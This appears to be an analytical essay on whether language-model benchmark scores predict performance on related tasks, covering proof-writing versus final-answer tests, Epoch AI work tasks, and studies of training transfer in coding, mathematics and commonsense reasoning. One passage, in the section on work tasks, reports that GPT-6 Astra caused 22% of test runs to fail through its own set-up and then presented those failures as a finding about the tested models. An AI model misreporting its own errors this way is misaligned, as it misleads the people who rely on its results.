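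Votes aren't a perfect criterion either, because programmers took a median of 7 seconds to choose, which is enough time to see whether a suggestion looks useful but not to test it. Much of the early difference between models also came from formatting. Many chat models repeated existing code or returned code in the wrong layout, so Chi and colleagues changed the instructions and removed the repeated parts automatically. On a separate test of filling gaps in code, these changes raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 7.4% to 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 56.1% to 73.0%. Programmers do fill gaps in code as part of their work, but a model can be bad at this for reasons that would hardly matter when repairing a whole project as an agent.

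In at least one case among newer models, software engineering scores predicted a weakness on other software engineering tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The research firm SemiAnalysis later tested Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields that specialist companies helped to write. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. The software engineering index predicted that weakness, but the overall index would not have. However, this is a single case, and it involves two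 versions of one developer's model.

### Final answers and written proofs

Proof writing is a natural way to test whether scores on mathematics benchmarks predict performance on other mathematical tasks. Most of these benchmarks check only the final answer, while mathematicians need arguments they can trust. Proofs require the same subject knowledge, but a model can't get full marks by guessing a pattern or testing a few cases.

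In early 2025, the same models appeared much stronger on tests with numerical answers than on tests requiring proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that models rivalled top human competitors on AIME, where the answer is a number. In the same study, experts graded models' solutions to the six proof problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and only Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved more than a trivial score, with 25%. Later that year, *MathArena* (2025) found that the best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the competitions it included, but scored below 40% on the proofs of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

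Those results show that proofs were harder, but because nearly every model scored close to zero, they give little evidence about whether proofs rank models differently. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) gives better evidence of a difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 found the right final answer about equally often, but only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a valid proof, notably fewer than for the other two.

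The gap has since narrowed for the strongest models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the difference between getting the answer right and reasoning soundly shrinks for the best and largest models, whereas a study from 2024 had found that it grew with size. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes an expanded version of MathArena, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USAMO proofs of 2026. The table gives its results for seven models, including a test called BrokenArXiv that asks models to prove false statements and counts a success if they decline:

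| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 9.2% |

Final-answer scores and proof scores rank 18 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order, and their Spearman correlation is 0.86. The two kinds of test now rank models in broadly similar ways, but with only seven models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.29 to 0.98. The comparison also has no control from outside mathematics, so it can't rule out that a general index would predict the proof scores just as well.

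The size of the gaps between models is much less consistent than their order. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points behind it on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 is fourth on final answers, sixth on proofs and last on BrokenArXiv, where it tried to prove nearly every false statement. For these seven models, BrokenArXiv scores have a correlation of 0.96 with proof scores but only 0.75 with final-answer scores. This hints that writing proofs and rejecting false claims both depend on something that final-answer tests don't measure, perhaps a habit of checking each step, but Opus accounts for most of the difference between the two correlations.

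*Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof competitions with only six problems can track the field's progress but can't reliably compare models. Scores also depend on the judge. Human reviewers confirmed the 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judge, gave the same solutions 66.1%. Larger problem sets would need many hours of expert work. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps run a test of research-level proofs, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

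*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) compares models' final answers with their proofs on the same research-level math problems. Research mathematicians wrote its 77 problems and grade each proof from 0 to 3. Many problems also have follow-up questions that ask for a final answer. One problem asks for a closed formula for the number of certain graphs of genus g, a measure of their complexity, and its follow-ups ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. One model found the closed formula and scored 3, while another gave a formula that requires adding up g terms and scored 2. A computer can evaluate either formula, so a model can answer the follow-ups correctly with only a partial solution.

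On the 45 problems with both a final-answer question and a proof question, final-answer accuracy and proof scores correlated at 0.51. GPT-5.4 came first on both. It solved 49% of the proof problems completely, compared with 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ranked in the same order on the USAMO proofs.

Final-answer scores will become less useful for predicting how well models write proofs as those scores approach 100%. GPT-5.5 already scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and another high-school competition, HMMT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems were among the hardest with checkable answers. Two models that both score 98% could still differ a great deal in how often their proofs are correct, how readable the proofs are, and whether the models admit when they can't find one.

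### Two models with equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI has compared models' scores on its benchmark index with their performance on work its staff do. In the first round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output with the checklists they would use for an employee. The score is the percentage of checklist items that the output met, and only 100% means that Epoch AI could hand over the task. The round included six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65% and were also within a few points of each other on the index.

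In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected about the same quality from both, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither model met the standard for an employee on any task.

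One pair of models isn't enough to show that the index is a poor predictor of work scores. Suppose the index correlated 0.8 with work scores, and those scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across models. Two models with the same index score would then differ by 17 points or more on work scores in nearly one case out of five. A set of 11 tasks is also small. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 6 points.

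On freelance work, by contrast, two models with equal scores on Epoch AI's index did about equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on that index in October. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, the share of paid freelance projects on which human judges consider a model's work at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 lists both models at about 21% on the Remote Labor Index and Fable 5.2 at 41.3%.

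Results on the work tasks suggest what the benchmarks leave out. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A model can't make that mistake on a benchmark question that comes with its own set-up and a single right answer.

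Even tests that imitate paid work may share this limitation. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job. Jobs also combine many abilities, so job performance is a better test of a general index than of a score for one category. To test whether a mathematics or coding score predicts performance at work, researchers would need work tasks that depend mainly on that ability, and enough models to separate its effect from that of general ability.

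## Whether training for one benchmark improves the others

Researchers need many models to separate a particular ability from general ability by comparing scores alone. A training experiment lets them learn more from a single model, because they choose what to improve and then retest the model. If two mathematics benchmarks measure one ability, training that improves it should raise both scores.

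### What transfer can show

This prediction holds only if the training raised the ability, and a higher score doesn't guarantee that. A model's score depends roughly on three things:

score = ability + preparation + noise

Training for one benchmark can raise a model's score through preparation, meaning anything that helps on that benchmark alone, such as familiarity with its answer format, its usual kinds of question or, in the extreme case of contamination, the test questions themselves. Suppose that training for one mathematics benchmark raises a model's score on it by 20 points and its score on another by 5. If both scores respond equally to mathematical ability, ability accounts for 5 points of the larger gain and preparation for the other 15. The benchmarks could still measure the same ability in models not specially prepared for either.

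Kipnis and colleagues found that training on some items from a set of benchmarks can improve scores on those items much more than on other items from the same benchmarks. Since transfer can be weak even within a benchmark, a failure to transfer between two mathematics benchmarks doesn't show that they measured different abilities in models trained on neither.

Successful transfer is also ambiguous. Both scores might rise because the benchmarks share a format, or because training improved an ability that every benchmark requires. If training on one mathematics benchmark raised scores on other mathematics benchmarks more than on coding or commonsense ones, that would be evidence for a specifically mathematical ability.

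### Training on SWE-bench-style work

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested how far coding skills carry over within a single project. The team, mostly from the software company JetBrains, chose Django, a framework for building websites, because 46% of the items in SWE-bench Verified come from it. They built three tasks from 359 of Django's methods, which are named blocks of code that each do one job:

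| Task | What the model receives | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A file with one method missing, and a description of that method | The whole method |
| Completion | A file that stops halfway through a method | The rest of the method |
| Repair | A file with one broken method, and the error report from Django's tests | A corrected method |

The model gets one attempt at each item, and Django's own tests decide whether the code works. Shibaev and colleagues ran seven public models that other teams had fine-tuned (trained further) on records of agents fixing reported faults, which is the work that SWE-bench tests. They also ran LiveCodeBench, whose competition problems have nothing to do with Django. The table gives each model's change in percentage points from the model it was built on:

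| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
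| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of the 28 other score changes were losses. Many of these are too small to mean much individually, since a score of 60% on 359 items has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, and these losses are the most surprising because repair is the Django task most like SWE-bench. Generation scores rose slightly for six of the seven models.

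SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM account for most of the losses. The other five models lost an average of only 1.6 points over the three Django tasks, so the training had little effect on them either way. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in the tags and extra text that an agent would use, which the scorer couldn't read. Across all seven models, 47% of the items that a model newly failed involved format errors of this kind, but the rest involved faulty code, so format can't explain all the losses.

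Shibaev and colleagues also ran the generation task with a scaffold, so that the model could work as an agent for up to ten steps. These are the percentages of methods that the models wrote correctly:

| Model | Answering directly | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B, built on it | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B, built on it | 66.6% | 39.6% |

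When the models worked as agents, training on fault repair did improve their results on writing new methods. Shibaev and colleagues still see a lack of transfer, because the fine-tuned models did no better as agents than the original ones did by answering directly. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, reached 63.5% with 75 steps. But the comparison suggests that these models mainly learned to work through a scaffold, which would also explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could write 64% of the Django methods yet solve only 7% of SWE-bench Verified. Working through a scaffold is a useful skill, but the gain on SWE-bench is poor evidence of better coding in general.

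Shibaev and colleagues then fine-tuned two models themselves, on one Django task at a time. All the training examples came from the same 3,180 methods, which did not overlap with the test methods. Gains on the task that a model trained for are in bold:

| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | **+7.0** | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
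| 32B, completion | +2.0 | **+14.5** | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | **+8.9** | −2.6 |
| 7B, generation | **+5.3** | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | **+13.1** | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | **+23.1** | −0.3 |

All six models improved at the task they were trained on, but only 5 of the 18 changes on other tasks were gains. Learning from thousands of Django methods therefore did not make the models better at Django work in general. Training for repair did improve generation at both model sizes, perhaps because repairing a method means writing out a whole method. Training for generation did not improve repair. Shibaev and colleagues attribute the large losses of the 7B model trained for completion to overfitting to the output format. They used a reasonable training recipe without searching for the best one, so a better recipe might transfer more.

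By contrast, Shibaev and colleagues remark that new general-purpose foundation models improve across many coding tasks and on benchmarks outside coding, which they consider stronger evidence of real progress. In their own tests, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points on generation, 13 on completion and 18 on repair. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on generation and completion but scored 7 points lower on repair.

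Broad improvement is consistent with a single coding ability, but also with Epoch AI's "contingent world", in which developers work on each skill separately. Across the study's eight commercial models, the Spearman correlation between scores is 0.55 for generation and completion, 0.26 for generation and repair, and 0.17 for completion and repair. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but these correlations don't show that the three tasks rank leading models in nearly the same order.

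### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on nothing but mathematics problems and then tested it on 12 benchmarks. They did this in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model tried the problems itself, and training strengthened whatever led to correct final answers. With imitation, known as supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce correct worked solutions from a larger model. Both versions used the same problems:

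| Group | Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| | LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
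| | HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Little reasoning | CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| | HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the average score rose by 26 points in mathematics, 21 in other reasoning and 8 in the last group. (Huan and colleagues give 60.0 as the new average for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.) If we take these gains at face value, training on mathematics helped other kinds of reasoning nearly as much as it helped mathematics.

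But most of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, and probably has little to do with mathematics. Huan and colleagues also trained a version on solutions that the larger model had written without extended reasoning. It gained less than 5 points in mathematics, but its ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The untrained model was probably not answering ACPBench in the expected form, which any training on well-formed answers would have fixed. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning improves scores in other reasoning by an average of 9.5 points.

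The same problem distorts Huan and colleagues' measure of transfer. Their transferability index divides the average relative gain in another group by the average relative gain in mathematics, and multiplies by 100. Scores on ACPBench started so low that their relative gain exceeds 500%. Leaving out ACPBench would reduce the index for other reasoning from about 80 to 15 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The version that improved least in mathematics has by far the highest index, 741.5, because the index divides by that small gain.

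Excluding ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised scores a lot within mathematics and less outside it, as would be expected if mathematical ability were partly separate. The larger gain may also reflect preparation, because the training problems came partly from MATH and, like the test problems, had final answers that a program could check. Transfer within mathematics was also uneven. Reinforcement learning added 43 points on AIME 2024 but only 6 on OlympiadBench, while imitation added 39 on AIME 2024 and lowered the OlympiadBench score by 3. AIME 2024 has few questions, but these differences are too large to be explained by chance.

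Between categories, the effect of training depended on the method. Training on mathematics problems raised the model's LiveCodeBench score by 11 points with reinforcement learning and lowered it by 8 with imitation. The starting model, the problems and the coding test were the same, so what the benchmarks measure can't explain the difference. With imitation alone, a researcher might have concluded that mathematics and coding are unrelated abilities, or with reinforcement learning alone, that they overlap.

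Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in more than 20 public models, though the models also differ in size, data and design. They attribute the losses after imitation to forgetting, because imitation changed the model's internal representations and word choices more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Some of the apparent forgetting may instead be a formatting problem. One score on HaluEval fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, and it seems more likely that the model stopped giving answers the scorer could read than that it lost nearly all its ability to spot invented facts.

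### Commonsense models in 2020

Before general-purpose chat models, researchers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each benchmark. In *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, Kejriwal and Shen (2020) used this practice to test whether training on one commonsense benchmark carries over to others. They fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on each of five benchmarks and tested every copy on all five. The benchmarks included aNLI, which asks for the likelier explanation of two observations, and CycIC, which covers everyday facts and simple logic.

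| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | **81.9%** | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | **83.5%** | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | **75.6%** | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | **76.9%** | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | **81.1%** |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

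When the training and test benchmarks differed, accuracy always fell, by between 7% and 57% of its original value. Kejriwal and Shen conclude that the models do not generalise well and may be relying on quirks of particular datasets. They note that the breadth of a benchmark didn't predict the losses. For example, accuracy held up best on PIQA, which covers only everyday physical knowledge.

Their measure of loss ignores guessing, which makes transfer to PIQA look better than it should. A model that guessed would still get 50% on PIQA, a loss of only 34%, but would lose 75% on CycIC. A fairer measure is how much of the advantage over guessing remains. On average, RoBERTa kept about half of it when trained on a different benchmark, with a range from 25% (HellaSwag to CycIC) to 79% (aNLI to PIQA). So the transfer was partial, and "fail to generalise" is too strong.

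The study lacks two comparisons, which limits what the remaining half can show. RoBERTa had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, and the study doesn't report how it would do with no commonsense training. The study also didn't include training RoBERTa on multiple-choice questions from another subject. If that training had helped just as much, the models would have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than anything about common sense.

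### Giving every model the same preparation

These experiments all trained a model for one benchmark and tested it on others. A different approach is to prepare every model for every benchmark and see whether the rankings then agree. To see why that could matter, take three invented models and two benchmarks that measure the same ability:

| Model | Ability | Preparation for benchmark 1 | Preparation for benchmark 2 | Score on 1 | Score on 2 |
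|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 15 | 0 | 65 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 60 |

The benchmarks rank two of the three pairs of models in opposite orders, although only one ability is involved. If preparation added 20 points to every model's score on both benchmarks, the scores on each would be 80, 70 and 60, and the rankings would be the same.

Developers train models on different text, so the models are unequally prepared for benchmarks. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares this to an exam for which some students happen to have studied the right material. One model may have seen many questions with short answers, and another a lot of mathematics. Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a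 filter that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark items and keeps the top 10% of the text for training.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models equal preparation for each of 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, then tested that copy on new questions from the same benchmark. The average Kendall correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked 76% of pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards, on average. The correlation rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

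The largest change was on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, whose average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters ranked around 50th on NQ-Open, next to a version of GPT-2 with 335 million. Afterwards, the Qwen model ranked around 14th and GPT-2 around 57th. The Qwen model's low score before fine-tuning was probably due to how it answered rather than a lack of knowledge.

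Zhang and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks into six categories. Their results show whether mathematics and commonsense benchmarks agree more among themselves than with the other five categories, whose averages count equally here:

| Pairs of benchmarks | Kendall correlation before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Two commonsense | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| One commonsense, one from another category | 0.61 | 0.76 |
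| Two mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| One mathematics, one from another category | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Equal preparation had opposite effects on the commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. The commonsense benchmarks were slightly distinct from the others before fine-tuning but not afterwards, which suggests that unequal preparation had made them distinct. The mathematics benchmarks became distinct only after fine-tuning. Format can't easily explain this, since GSM8K requires free responses and MathQA is multiple choice. But these were the only two mathematics benchmarks, so the result needs to be confirmed with more. The study included no coding benchmarks.

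The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one factor dominates model potential, their term for how well a model does after adapting to a task. They suggest that the smaller components in ordinary scores may come from differences in exposure to particular tasks.

Potential may not be the ability that benchmarks were supposed to measure. If a developer trains a model on a lot of mathematics, some of what it gains is real mathematical ability, and fine-tuning every rival on up to 50,000 questions could hide that advantage. The advantage would still matter to someone who wants to use the model as released. Zhang therefore recommends ordinary testing for choosing a model to use immediately, and testing after fine-tuning for choosing one to adapt.

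The agreement could also reflect scale more than a shared ability. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the dominant factor rise with the computing power used to train them. Fine-tuning may remove differences in format and exposure, leaving mostly differences in scale. The choice of benchmarks probably raised the agreement slightly too, because Zhang and colleagues left out five on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve.

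Some evidence suggests that model rankings after fine-tuning reflect differences that existed before it. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by how well they predicted recent text from Wikipedia and two other sites before fine-tuning. For base models, this ranking had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For models already trained to follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.51, perhaps because that training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

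### Whether gains in mathematics are gains in ability

Training models to imitate solutions prepares them poorly for difficult mathematics, because the outcome depends on which solutions they imitate. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that the choice of training data changed one model's accuracy on MATH-500 by more than 16 points. They instead used reinforcement learning, training the model first on one question with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often to each question. The choice of the first question changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

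This preparation brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, which had disagreed strongly, much closer together. The rankings on GSM8K and a shortened version of GSM-Plus, its rewritten counterpart, agreed both before and after. For these benchmarks, at least, much of the disagreement within mathematics seems to come from preparation.

Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained to reason better. The trained versions led by an average of 27 points in the scores those teams reported. After every model had received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, and the original model beat several of the trained ones. Only a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may reflect familiarity with the task. If so, when scores rise on several mathematics benchmarks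 at once, as Huan and colleagues found, part of the rise could come from preparation that helps on all of them.

But the preparation was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may have given the original model the same real improvement the other teams had given theirs. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by preparing models on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half, where accuracy was nearly the same. That rules out memorised answers as the main explanation, but better reasoning would also carry over to the other half. Testing the prepared models on coding or logic would help to separate better reasoning from familiarity with mathematics questions, which should be of little use there.
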